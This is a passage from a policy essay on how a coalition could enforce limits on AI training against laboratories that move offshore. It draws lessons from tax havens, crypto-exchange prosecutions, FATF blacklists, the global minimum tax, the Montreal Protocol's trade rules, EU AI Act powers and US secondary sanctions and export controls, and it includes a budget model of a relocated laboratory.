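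Tax Justice Network's *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) is far less optimistic. It puts undeclared offshore wealth at $13.6 trillion and identifies the United States as the most popular place to hide money by 2021. The total looks too high, since Oxfam, another campaigning organisation, estimates all offshore wealth in 2023, declared or not, at $13.25 trillion. But other evidence supports the point about the United States. Godar and Vergara note that American banks need not report who is behind an account in a company's name. Latin Americans keep 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. Information exchange formally covers 76% of their offshore wealth, but if American accounts stay secret in practice, coverage drops to 44%. Having one large country outside the agreement has therefore done far more harm in Latin America than in Denmark, where the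 effect has been small.

### Sweden's tax on share trading

In 1984 Sweden introduced a tax on share trades that totaled 1% of the price for a purchase and later sale, and in July 1986 it doubled the rate. The tax applied only to trades made through a Swedish broker. Steven Umlauf, in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock Market* (1993), found that after the doubling, 60% of the trading in the 11 most actively traded Swedish shares moved to London. This was more than 30% of all trading in Swedish shares, and by 1990 London's share of the total had reached about half. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991.

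In this case the trading itself had moved, and London brokers now did the work that Stockholm brokers used to do. It could move within months because it needed little more than telephones, and London already had the brokers. The companies whose shares they traded stayed in Sweden with their factories.

A trader will leave when the tax saved is greater than the cost of trading somewhere else. Sweden doubled its rate, which increased the saving without raising the cost of leaving. Britain also taxes share purchases, at 0.5%, but its tax applies, with a few exceptions, to shares in British companies wherever the buyer and broker are. Moving the trade to New York does not avoid the tax, which still raises billions of pounds a year.

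### Two crypto exchanges

Binance and FTX, two cryptocurrency exchanges, tried to choose their regulators. Binance started in China in 2017, soon moved to Japan and then announced a move to Malta. Later its founder, Changpeng Zhao, said it had no headquarters. FTX moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021. Both officially kept Americans off their main exchanges and set up separate companies to serve them.

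American prosecutors could charge the cryptocurrency exchange Binance because it had American customers. A business that transmits money for people in the United States has to register there and check for money laundering, wherever its offices are. According to the Justice Department, Binance kept its largest American customers and helped them hide their locations. It also matched them with users in Iran, in trades worth at least $898 million, which violated American sanctions. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty as well. He served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

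American prosecutors charged FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with defrauding customers, American investors and lenders, and much of the money had passed through American bank accounts. The Bahamas has an extradition treaty with the United States, and its police arrested him in December 2022 at the Americans' request. He was in New York nine days later, and a court there eventually sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

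A lightly regulated jurisdiction therefore did not protect either founder, but each had a business that needed American customers or money. A laboratory funded by its host government would need neither, and that government would be unlikely to extradite anyone for work it had invited. Prosecution was also slow. Binance pleaded guilty six years after it was founded, when it was already the world's largest crypto exchange.

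### Blacklists that work through banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has no power to punish anyone. It publishes two lists of countries. For those on the black list, which has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, the FATF calls on governments to make banks apply extra checks or stronger measures. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix weaknesses in their controls.

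Banks do most of the enforcement. A payment between countries usually passes through accounts that banks hold with one another. Once a country is on a list, a foreign bank has to spend more to check each payment and runs a greater risk of a fine. If the country is small, the bank may close the accounts because the business no longer justifies the expense and risk.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, covers 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. It estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Some of this very large effect may reflect the problems that put countries on the list. An earlier study of payment messages (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments, while the number they sent did not change.

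Grey-listing may hurt rich countries less. The FATF put the United Arab Emirates on the grey list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the government had tightened its controls. Foreign investment in the country still reached a record in 2022. A similar list of countries that hosted banned AI research might put pressure on a poor host, but it would be a weaker threat to the Gulf states that have the chips.

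### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinationals with annual revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The order in which governments may collect the tax gives the agreement much of its force.

Suppose a group books €100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring deductions, the group owes another €10 million. The haven may collect this. If it does not, the country where the group is headquartered may. If that country does not either, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group operates divide the €10 million, half according to where its employees are and half according to where its buildings and machines are.

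A haven that refuses to take part therefore no longer saves its customers any money and gives up revenue to other governments. Bermuda had no general corporate income tax until it introduced one of 15% in 2025. The United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Switzerland, three of the possible hosts for a displaced laboratory, have also adopted top-up taxes. The agreement taxes real activity more lightly. Companies can exempt a small percentage of their payroll and of the value of their buildings and machines in each country, so a company with a factory in a haven can still pay less tax.

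The United States objected to other countries taxing its companies' profits. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the undertaxed profits rule, but dropped it after the G7 governments agreed in June to treat American companies separately. The wider group of countries accepted this in January 2026, so multinationals with American headquarters are now exempt from the headquarters rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on the grounds that the United States has minimum taxes of its own. They still owe any top-up tax that a haven itself charges. But a haven that abolished its top-up tax could again offer them a saving, because other countries could no longer collect the difference under those two rules.

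### What carries over to AI

The tax evidence suggests that coverage matters more than strictness. The best-known comparison, between automatic reporting and the treaties of 2009, does not prove this. Automatic reporting worked much better, but it was both broader and stricter, so either change could explain the improvement. The movement of deposits is better evidence. From 2005, under a European directive issued in 2003, several havens withheld tax on the interest they paid to EU residents, at a rate that rose to 35%. This rule was strict, but Singapore, Hong Kong and others stayed outside it. Johannesen and Zucman found that the money displaced by later treaties went only to havens that had neither joined the directive nor signed a treaty with the saver's country. In Sweden, too, a stricter rule without wider coverage drove out more of the activity.

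For an AI agreement, this is a reason to prefer a moderate limit that nearly every country with many chips accepts over a strict one that several reject. But a limit set above the dangerous level would be useless however many countries signed it.

A large cluster is much harder to move than a deposit or a trading desk, but its legal owner can change in an afternoon. A rule based on where companies are headquartered would therefore invite the same kind of avoidance as corporate tax, and US exemptions for chip exports already depend partly on where a company is based. MIRI's draft mostly avoids this problem because it applies to chips on the parties' territory, whoever owns them.

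Rented chips are closer to bank accounts, because a laboratory could hire computing power in a member state through a chain of shell companies, each buying too little to attract attention. Cloud providers would then need a duty like that of banks to find out who is really behind a customer and report it without being asked. The American gap shows what happens if a large country exempts its own providers from that duty.

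The minimum tax also has a remedy that an AI agreement would lack. If a haven does not collect the tax, other countries can collect it instead, but they cannot undo a dangerous training run by imposing a charge afterwards.

In both bank reporting and the minimum tax, the United States got much of the benefit while keeping its own banks or companies partly exempt. Other governments accepted this because an agreement without full American participation still brought in revenue. But an AI agreement that exempted American laboratories would leave out most of the developers it was meant to cover.

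## Denying markets and sanctioning those who deal with offshore developers

A coalition may have no access to the country where a relocated laboratory works, but it can still restrict the laboratory's trade. Market-access denial reduces the laboratory's income by barring its products from the coalition's markets. Secondary sanctions penalise third parties, such as banks and chip suppliers, that continue to deal with the laboratory. For example, a foreign bank could lose its accounts with the coalition's banks. These sanctions limit what the laboratory can buy with its remaining money.

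### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for denying market access. A new International AI Organization would agree minimum safety standards with national regulators. It would then examine each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certify the countries that passed. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and stop selling AI chips to them. National regulators would supervise the companies, so foreign inspectors would not see the leading laboratories' methods. A small country could, however, ask the organisation to do its monitoring.

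The standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. MIRI's draft would instead ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but certification could support either rule.

A blacklisted laboratory can change its name or sell through a new company, but a new name does not help if the host country loses its certificate. Local businesses unconnected to the laboratory then lose foreign customers too, which gives them a reason to press their government to close the laboratory.

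The proposed import ban covers AI services and any goods whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country, so a carmaker that designed a part with a banned model could lose its export markets. A customs officer cannot tell that the model was used by inspecting the car, so enforcement would depend on company records and audits. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products.

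Aviation offers one model for denying market access. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and it can bar the airlines of a country that does not. A similar ban would be harder to enforce against offshore AI developers, because they can serve users over the internet, while an aircraft has to land at an airport.

Governments often leave it to others to punish rule-breakers, because punishment reduces trade and goodwill. Trager and colleagues would therefore certify a country only if its own law already contained the trade bans. A government that wanted to spare a violator would then have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that this version is harder to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left. They also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others,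 which found that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade with non-parties partly to stop factories from relocating, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The other aim was to persuade more countries to join, and Duncan Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

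UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out the restrictions, which came in stages. Parties had to stop importing the first group of chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. They also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban those too. They had to decide by 1994 whether they could ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them.

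In 1993 the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided that it was not feasible to ban imports of products made with ozone-depleting substances but not containing them. A circuit board that a factory has cleaned with a banned solvent looks like any other board. An illegally trained AI model is the same kind of product, so an AI agreement would most need to copy the ban that the Montreal parties gave up.

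Another rule would be easier to copy. It let a non-party keep trading if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the limits and had reported its data. A government that disliked joining treaties could avoid the bans by following the rules without joining. An AI agreement could offer the same terms to a country that might host relocating developers.

Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol. The trade rules probably helped, but nobody can isolate their effect, because rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Illegal trade still occurred, and estimates once put it at 10–20% of legal trade, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025). In the 2010s, factories in eastern China illegally produced one of the banned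 gases, and scientists traced it by sampling the air, a method that would not detect an illegal training run.

### What the European Union can already do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to keep a general-purpose AI model out of the EU. It may ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). This is the last of three steps, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents and then test the model, with access to its source code if necessary. Developers that break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

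For a laboratory with annual sales of $10 billion, a 3% fine would be $300 million. If it made a fifth of those sales in Europe, losing that market would cost it $2 billion a year, so exclusion is a much stronger threat than the fine.

The Commission has started cautiously. It prefers to talk informally with developers before using its formal powers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

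The law would also need a new ground for exclusion, because it requires developers to document their models and reduce the risks but doesn't cover whether the training broke an international agreement. A relocated laboratory could exceed a treaty's limit, meet the law's requirements and still sell its model in the EU. The EU also depends on developers and their governments for access to models. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that European officials waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the American export order. A laboratory under foreign protection might refuse access, although the Commission could treat the refusal as a reason to bar the model.

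### App stores, cloud firms and payment networks

A government cannot read every query that crosses its border, so it would have to enforce a ban by giving orders to the companies between the laboratory and its customers.

*App stores* can remove a product from most phones within hours. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that create fake nude images of people without their consent. The same day, the Commission asked Google Play and Apple's App Store how they were stopping users from downloading such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In January 2025 Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores when a law took effect that exposed them to fines of up to $5,000 per user. President Trump then suspended enforcement, and the stores restored the app in February.

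Cloud companies could refuse to offer a banned model or run copies of it, and close the accounts of anyone who resold it. The law would first have to define what they may not import. Export rules already fit online services badly, as Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, and an import ban would have the same problem. The ban could perhaps avoid this problem by prohibiting companies from supplying a model's answers to anyone in the country, wherever the model runs.

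Banks and card networks would block payments to offshore developers. The United States did this to online gambling in October 2006, when it made it illegal to process payments for unlawful gambling sites. PartyGaming, a poker company based in Gibraltar and listed in London, earned about three quarters of its revenue from Americans and left the American market at once. Some privately owned rivals stayed. In 2011 American prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, alleging that their companies had disguised gamblers' payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls. An AI laboratory that wanted to raise money from the public would probably leave a market that blocked its payments, as PartyGaming did, but one with private backers might risk staying.

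### Secondary sanctions

Ordinary sanctions bind a country's own citizens and companies. Secondary sanctions make foreigners choose between doing business with the target and doing business with the country imposing the sanctions, even if dealing with the target is legal where they live. They put most pressure on banks. A bank in Istanbul that handles dollar payments normally needs an account with a bank in New York, and the US Treasury can order the New York bank to close that account.

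A bank that cares only about profit will drop a risky customer if

*p × L > g*

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *L* the profit that the bank would lose with its dollar business, and *g* the profit from the customer. If the customer brings in $5 million a year and the dollar business $2 billion, any chance above 0.25% is enough. The same threat has no force against a small bank that does no business in dollars.

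On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order authorising sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Banks in Turkey, the UAE and China soon began to delay or refuse Russian payments, including payments for ordinary goods. Turkish exports to Russia were about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier, and Chinese exports were almost 16% lower in March. The Treasury seems to have waited until January 2025 to sanction a foreign bank under the order, a small one in Kyrgyzstan, so most of the effect came from the threat of sanctions.

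The fall in Chinese trade did not last. Traders turned to small regional banks and payment agents in third countries, and Chinese exports to Russia were about 4% higher in 2024 than in 2023. The sanctions made payments slower and more expensive but did not stop them.

The Iranian case shows how little a government that opposes another country's sanctions can do to protect its own companies from them. In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and announced that it would restore sanctions. The EU still supported the agreement, and in August it updated its blocking statute to forbid European companies from complying with the restored sanctions. The companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up its stake in a gas project worth about $4.8 billion. It had explained in May that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that Americans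 owned more than 30% of its shares. A company could usually avoid the blocking statute by saying that it had left for commercial reasons.

Trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran without using dollars, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Redwood Research cites the US sanctions on Iran as evidence that the United States would put similar pressure on allies over AI.

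Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to well under a million in 2020, then recovered to roughly 1.5 million by 2024. Nearly all of the oil went to China, much of it to small private refineries that had no American business to lose.

### The foreign direct product rule

US export law normally covers goods that are in the United States or come from there. The foreign direct product rule extends it to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or machinery. For example, a Taiwanese factory that uses American machines may need an American licence to deliver a chip that a Chinese company designed. Almost every factory that makes advanced chips uses such machines, so the rule gives the US government some control over most of the world's supply.

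The United States used the foreign direct product rule most forcefully against Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. In May 2019 the Commerce Department restricted American sales to the company, but Huawei could still buy chips from TSMC in Taiwan. In 2020 the department extended the rule to chips made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped deliveries that September.

| Huawei | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
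|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, billion yuan | 891 | 637 | 642 | 704 | 862 |
| Research spending, billion yuan | 142 | 143 | 162 | 165 | 180 |

Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand. Yet it spent slightly more on research that year, and by 2024 it had regained most of the lost revenue, using advanced chips that SMIC made in China. About 71% of its revenue in 2024 came from China, up from 59% in 2019. Huawei also got round the rule. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI processors, on orders that other companies had placed for Huawei.

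Huawei survived because it had a huge home market, a government that wanted it to succeed, and a domestic chip industry that could learn to replace TSMC. A laboratory in the Gulf would have at most the government support. China was also the main route by which Russia and Iran evaded sanctions, so sanctions should work considerably better for a coalition that includes it. This is untested, because the United States and China have never jointly imposed such sanctions on an AI developer or chip company.

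The rule might also be extended to AI models. The abandoned Biden rule of January 2025 would have applied it to some model weights that developers abroad had trained on advanced chips. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter covered re-export of the company's models from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. A second letter two weeks later exempted certain "trusted partners" for one of the models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). A coalition could use the same method to threaten anyone who hosted a relocated laboratory's model, while licensing exceptions for safety testing. However, a claim over a foreign laboratory's model would be harder to defend than these claims over an American company's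 models.

### A laboratory that costs $10 billion a year

Suppose a relocated laboratory has costs of $10 billion a year and sales that just cover them. It spends $3 billion on serving customers, which falls in proportion to sales, and $7 billion on research, including training and staff. This is close to how Epoch thought OpenAI divided its computing costs in 2024. If the coalition bars a laboratory that makes a share *c* of its sales there, and a state patron adds *S* billion dollars, the laboratory has

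*7 × (1 − c) + S*

billion dollars left for research. Suppose also that it needs $5 billion a year for research to stay near the frontier. The last column of the table assumes that secondary sanctions raise the price of this research by half, because the laboratory has to pay smugglers and middlemen.

| Share of sales in the coalition | Revenue lost | Left for research | Patron must add | Patron must add if sanctions raise costs by half |
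|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $8 billion | $1.4 billion | $3.6 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 60% | $6 billion | $2.8 billion | $2.2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 40% | $4 billion | $4.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 20% | $2 billion | $5.6 billion | Nothing | $1.9 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $6.3 billion | Nothing | $1.2 billion |

If the laboratory has no patron and makes more than about 29% of its sales in the coalition, the import ban pushes it below $5 billion. Private investors could fill the gap for a time, but a do-not-assist rule would bar those in member states from doing so. A laboratory that sells mostly outside the coalition survives the ban and is hurt only by the higher costs in the last column, so secondary sanctions matter most against a developer with few customers in the coalition.

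If the laboratory has a patron, the outcome depends on the patron's wealth. Even $6.1 billion a year would be less than 1% of what Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds hold, but a country with a national income of $30 billion would have to spend about a fifth of that income. Few governments would do so for long unless they expected the laboratory to build something that would change their country's position in the world.

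Even in the worst row of the table, the laboratory has $1.4 billion left. At 2025 prices this would buy about 45,000 H100s, which with ideal scaling could repeat the training of Grok 4 in a little over four months. Power, buildings and salaries would take much of the money, but the rest would still pay for a training run far above MIRI's limit. Lost revenue can therefore push a laboratory out of commercial competition without bringing it back within the agreement, and to bring it back the coalition has to stop it from spending its remaining money on chips.

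### Free downloads and resale

A laboratory could publish its model's weights for anyone to use, leaving the coalition no sales to block. When Italy's data-protection authority acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights. A coalition could forbid companies and cloud firms to run a banned model, and most would probably obey because they are audited and have reputations to protect. It could do little about people who ran the model on their own machines. However, free downloads would spread the model's capabilities without replacing much of the laboratory's lost income.

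Resale does bring in money. A company in a third country could put its own name on an assistant that passes every question to the banned model. If a quarter of the lost sales in the table's first row came back this way and the resellers kept a fifth of the price, the laboratory would receive $1.6 billion, spend $0.6 billion serving these customers, and have $2.4 billion for research instead of $1.4 billion. The ban on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI is meant to catch such resellers, but regulators would need to see where a reseller sends its customers' questions.

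### Developers who want capability more than sales

Denying market access is weakest against a laboratory that does not seek customers. A wealthy backer could pay for a small group's 1,000 H100s, so the group would not need revenue. The certification plan also excludes AI that a state develops under its own authority for military or intelligence purposes. Unless the agreement closed this gap, a host state could move the laboratory into its defence ministry and argue that the standards no longer applied.

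Supporters of containment can answer that such a laboratory still needs suppliers. Secondary sanctions and the foreign direct product rule put pressure on those suppliers, who do have other customers to lose. This argument is strong when the laboratory needs new chips every year, but weak if the host bought enough chips before the agreement.

### Challenges under trade law

A host country could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that a ban discriminates against its companies. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably be lawful, because WTO treaties allow measures to protect life, health and a country's essential security interests. They acknowledge some doubt about whether trade law covers AI and whether the exceptions apply to the way a product was made.

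A dispute over shrimp suggests that world trade rules can allow a coalition to deny its markets to countries that don't limit AI development. The United States banned shrimp from countries unless it had certified that they made their fishing boats protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it required other countries to use essentially the same methods it did. In 2001 they approved a revised version that accepted equally effective methods. A coalition would therefore be safer from legal challenge if it certified any country with effective limits on AI, including countries that hadn't joined the agreement.

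A host country that challenged a ban at the WTO might win and still gain little. The WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved. Trade law is more likely to give a reluctant member an excuse not to enforce a ban than to force a determined coalition to lift one.

### Rival payment systems

Each use of financial sanctions gives other countries a reason to build systems that the sanctions cannot reach. China's cross-border payment system, CIPS, handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, 43% more than in 2023. But the dollar was still on one side of 89% of currency trades in April 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

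If China joined the agreement, the coalition could also exclude a laboratory from CIPS, and a host would have few alternatives. But the agreement may be years away, and if the United States uses secondary sanctions freely until then, more banks will have learned to manage without dollars by the time it needs those sanctions for AI. The coalition could slow this shift away from dollars by keeping its sanctions narrow and stating what would end them, as MIRI's draft requires for the more forceful protective actions.

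### Allies

Governments may hesitate to punish a friendly country such as the UAE, and some people already doubt that European officials will confront American laboratories. Redwood suggests limiting the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only a company's leaders and cutting it off from particular services, such as American cloud computing. That would spare the host country's other industries, but those industries would then lose their reason to lobby against the laboratory.

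Making trade bans a condition of certification would only partly help. A government that did not want to punish an ally could press the organisation to certify that ally, and Trager and colleagues expect the great powers to disagree about how to run such a body. The aviation system offers a partial remedy, because the United States makes its own assessments alongside the international ones. A country with a large market could likewise refuse a laboratory's products even if the organisation had certified the laboratory's host country. But if the United States, China and the EU each kept their own list of banned laboratories, a laboratory left off any one list could still sell in that market.
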